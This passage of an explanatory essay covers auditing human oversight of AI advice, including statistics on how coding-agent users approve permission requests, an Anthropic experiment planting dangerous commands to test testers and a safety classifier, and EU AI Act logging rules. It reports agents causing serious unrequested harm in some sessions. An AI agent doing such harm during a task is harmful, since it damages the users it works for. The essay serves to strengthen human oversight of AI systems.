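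where *p* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Nobody knows *p* yet, so the hospital uses 0.5, which gives the largest answer: 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 385 audits. If it had picked cases from all 10,000 scans, it would have needed about 4,800 audits to include 385 disagreements, so it pays to identify the disagreements first.

The hospital needs 385 audits if it treats the 800 cases as a sample of future disagreements. If it cares only about these 800, about 260 audits are enough, because they cover about a third of the cases. It needs more if it wants a separate estimate for each type of case. With five types of 160 disagreements each, the same precision within each type would take about 114 audits per type, or 570 in all.

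If the AI is right in 231 of the 385, or 60 per cent, the doctor is right in the other 40 per cent, because each scan has only two possible readings. Always following the AI instead of the doctor's first reading would then give 0.08 × 20, or 1.6, percentage points more correct readings, which is 160 in 10,000. The margin of error is about 0.8 points.

Auditing only disagreements can't find a tumour that the doctor and the AI both missed. If they are both wrong in 2 per cent of the 9,200 cases where they agree, those audits will miss 184 errors. The hospital therefore needs to audit a random sample of agreements as well. With 150 audits, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one shared error if the rate is 2 per cent. If it audits 300 agreements and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent, which could still mean up to about 92 errors.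 Estimating a rate of 2 per cent to within 1 percentage point would take about 750 audits. A high rate would mean that the doctor and the AI need help from a third source.

### What approval records leave out

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands, often pausing for a developer's permission, already produce detailed logs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31 per cent of developers used such agents in 2025 and 59 per cent in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. Wu and colleagues also asked 203 developers how they supervise their agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses almost 18,000 real sessions that developers agreed to share. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for its own agent, and The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic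 study of how much freedom users give that agent.

| What people did | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a request for permission | 97% of requests | Anthropic |
| Rejected a plan the agent proposed | 39% of plans | Anthropic |
| Let the agent run without asking for approval | About 20% of new users' sessions | The Decoder |
| Interrupted the agent | 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
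| Corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure | 45.7% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| Kept the code it wrote | 59.4% of the code | Baumann and colleagues |
| Often approved some type of action without close review | 64% of developers | Wu and colleagues |
| Logged or audited the agent's actions | 20% of developers | Wu and colleagues |

Developers seem to approve almost every permission request but object in nearly half of conversation turns. They apparently review plans and finished code more closely than single commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some type of action without close review.

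None of these figures measures appropriate reliance. Suppose 100 of 100,000 permission requests are for dangerous commands, and users reject 3,000 requests in all, including 14 of the dangerous ones. The approval rate is 97 per cent. If users caught all 100 dangerous commands and treated the other requests as before, it would be 96.9 per cent. Developers kept more of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything (65 per cent) than in sessions where they shared the writing (56 per cent), but Baumann and colleagues point out that the code may have been better or the developers may have checked it less.

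Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands overall. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent.

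| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

An audit of only the 806 disagreements would put the classifier's accuracy at 99 per cent. It would miss the 110 commands that both the classifier and the testers let through, which make up 45 per cent of the cases where they agreed. Every planted command was dangerous, so that share is much higher than it would be in ordinary work, where nearly all agreements would concern safe commands. It also means the experiment can't measure how often the classifier blocks safe commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support making the classifier the default.

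Everyday logs lack most of what this experiment supplied. They record the agent's request and the developer's reply, but not what the developer would have done alone or what a rejected command would have done. When an action runs without asking the developer, there is no human decision to record. Baumann and colleagues' data also include only sessions in which the developer committed some code, so sessions in which the developer gave up on the agent's work are missing. An AI judge gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. If one session in five had gone unrecorded and deserved a zero, the true average would be about 59.

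A software team could fill many of these gaps more easily than a hospital, because its rejected options often survive. When a developer deletes an agent's code and writes her own, the log may still hold both versions. The team could run each version on a copy of the project as it stood that day, using tests that neither author had seen. It could also run a random share of rejected commands on a disposable copy, audit a share of approved ones, and record whether someone later had to undo the change. Of these ideas, only the planted command has been tested directly, and that test measured how often people caught danger, not whether hearing the results improved their judgement.

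### What EU law requires

Under *Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, AI systems classed as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system, both after it goes on sale and while it is in use. The article gives a minimum list of entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. It includes the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

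The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, override their output and stop them. The Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, subject to data protection law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the same log-keeping duty for providers.

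These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

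None of these articles requires an organisation to record the overseer's provisional choice, how likely she was to accept the AI's recommendation, or the outcome of the rejected option. A hospital could follow the logging rules and still be unable to tell whether its doctors override the AI at the right times. Six months may also be too short a time to keep the logs, since a borrower can default in the second year of a loan and a cancer can appear three years after a mammogram.

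Technical standards may add detail. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft on logging, went to national members for comment in May, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page lists an international logging standard with a European version in preparation. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the models. This is sensible, but a record of overrides alone would leave out cases where the overseer disagreed with the AI but gave way.

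### Showing overseers the results

An overseer could see each result as it arrives, or totals for each type of case. Individual results are vivid, and she may remember why she disagreed with the AI. But the experiments on learning suggest that she will give too much weight to the latest results and too little to rare disasters. Totals take longer because they need more cases, but they are better evidence of where the AI is reliable.

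Suppose the 385 audited disagreements include 100 scans of children:

| | Disagreements audited | AI right | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 285 | 196 (69%) | 63–74% |
| Children | 100 | 35 (35%) | 26–44% |
| All | 385 | 231 (60%) | 55–65% |

A doctor who looked only at the bottom row would accept the AI's reading whenever they disagreed, which would have given 231 correct readings. Using the rows above it, she would accept the AI's reading for adults and override it for children, which would have given 261. If she relied on only her last five disagreements about children, there is a 24 per cent chance that the AI would have been right in at least three of them, and she might well conclude that it was better than she was.

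The totals must also allow for how the hospital chose its audits. It checked 385 of 800 disagreements but, say, only 300 of 9,200 agreements, of which 294 were correct. The AI was right in 77 per cent of the 685 audits, but weighting each group by its share of all 10,000 cases raises the figure to 95 per cent. An overseer who saw only the raw figure might trust the AI too little and start overriding it.

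A reasonable display would therefore start with weighted totals for each type of case, including the number of cases and the margin of error, and then show the overseer a few examples of each type. Software should pick the examples at random, because choosing memorable failures would bring back the bias that the totals remove. She should see the AI's successes and failures both when she accepted its answer and when she overrode it. This design is an inference from experiments on gambles, advice and clinical feedback. An organisation could test it by randomly giving some overseers totals and others single cases, then comparing their accuracy in later disagreements with the AI.

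### Is random assignment fair?

Many people will object to choosing a patient's treatment at random. A hospital can limit the harm by randomizing only when the doctor has declared beforehand that she considers the two drugs about equally good, and the patient consents. Software then picks one with a known probability and logs the choice. Doctors and patients already accept this in clinical trials, but using it routinely to check an AI's advice is still a proposal.

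Choosing a drug at random is easiest to justify in close cases, but these are often the least informative. Suppose 200 of 800 disagreements qualify, and each drug goes to 100 patients. If the AI's choice cures 4 fewer patients in every hundred, the draw leads to 4 fewer recoveries than always using the doctor's choice. The hospital would probably not detect a difference this small, because the margin of error could be as much as 14 percentage points. The trial is more useful when the doctor is wrong to think the drugs equal. If one cures 20 more patients in every hundred, the trial has about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

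The draw also provides no information about patients for whom the doctor is sure, because they never enter it. For these patients, the hospital has to rely on panels or on results from hospitals with different practices.

### Cost and privacy

At ten minutes each, the 385 disagreement audits and 300 agreement audits would take 114 hours of expert time. A hospital that can't spare that much time could accept a margin of error of 10 points instead of 5, which needs only 97 disagreement audits, and reduce the agreement audits to 150. This would take about 41 hours. The definitive tests may cost far more than the reviewers, so the total cost depends heavily on the task. Whether the audits are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong decision does and how many decisions the results will guide.

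A log detailed enough to reconstruct each decision also contains a lot about patients and staff. Before releasing their data, Baumann and colleagues used software to remove names, contact details and passwords, and they included only public projects whose developers had opted in. A hospital can't remove everything sensitive, because a reviewer may need the patient's age and illness to judge the decision. The hospital could store identities separately, give only reviewers access and delete entries once the last useful outcome is recorded.

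The overseer also needs protection from managers who punish every override that turns out badly. Otherwise, she has a reason to accept whatever the AI recommends, or to look at its answer before entering her own. The log would then show fewer disagreements even though her judgement had not improved.

### AI graders and late outcomes

A second AI could do the audits at little cost, but it may share the first AI's errors. Suppose it grades the 385 disagreements, in which the first AI was right 231 times. If it passes every correct answer and half of the 154 wrong ones, it will mark 308 answers correct, putting the first AI's accuracy at 80 per cent instead of 60. Having AI grade more cases won't reveal this error.

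Human checks on a random sample can show how often an AI grader is wrong. If experts review 80 of the 308 answers that the grader passed and find 20 wrong, the hospital can estimate that a quarter of the 308 were wrong and recover the true figure of 231 correct answers. It should also check a sample of the answers that the grader failed. Baumann and colleagues checked their AI judges against human labels and still warn against taking the judges' labels at face value. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system called FRAME, which logs whether people used, ignored or overrode an AI in realistic tasks, and has both people and an AI judge score the results. Differences between the two sets of scores show where the AI judge needs correcting.

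Such a check would improve Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, an AI grader found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. If the grader and the classifier overlook the same kinds of harm, the classifier's sessions will look safer than they were. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks.

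Late outcomes cause a separate bias. Suppose 90 of 100 patients recover on the AI's drug, but doctors confirm a recovery only after three months, while the other 10 return still sick within two weeks. One month after treatment, every recorded outcome is a failure. The hospital should count unfinished cases separately and compare drugs only among patients treated equally long ago. An early sign, such as a fever that has gone by day three, can help if it predicted recovery in older cases.

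Sometimes developers replace the AI before its results are complete. For a task with a correct answer, the stored cases are still useful, because the hospital can run the new version on them and compare its answers with the known outcomes. The developers must not have trained the new version on those cases, or it will score better on them than on new patients. For the two antibiotics, the old outcomes help only where the new version recommends the drug the patient received.
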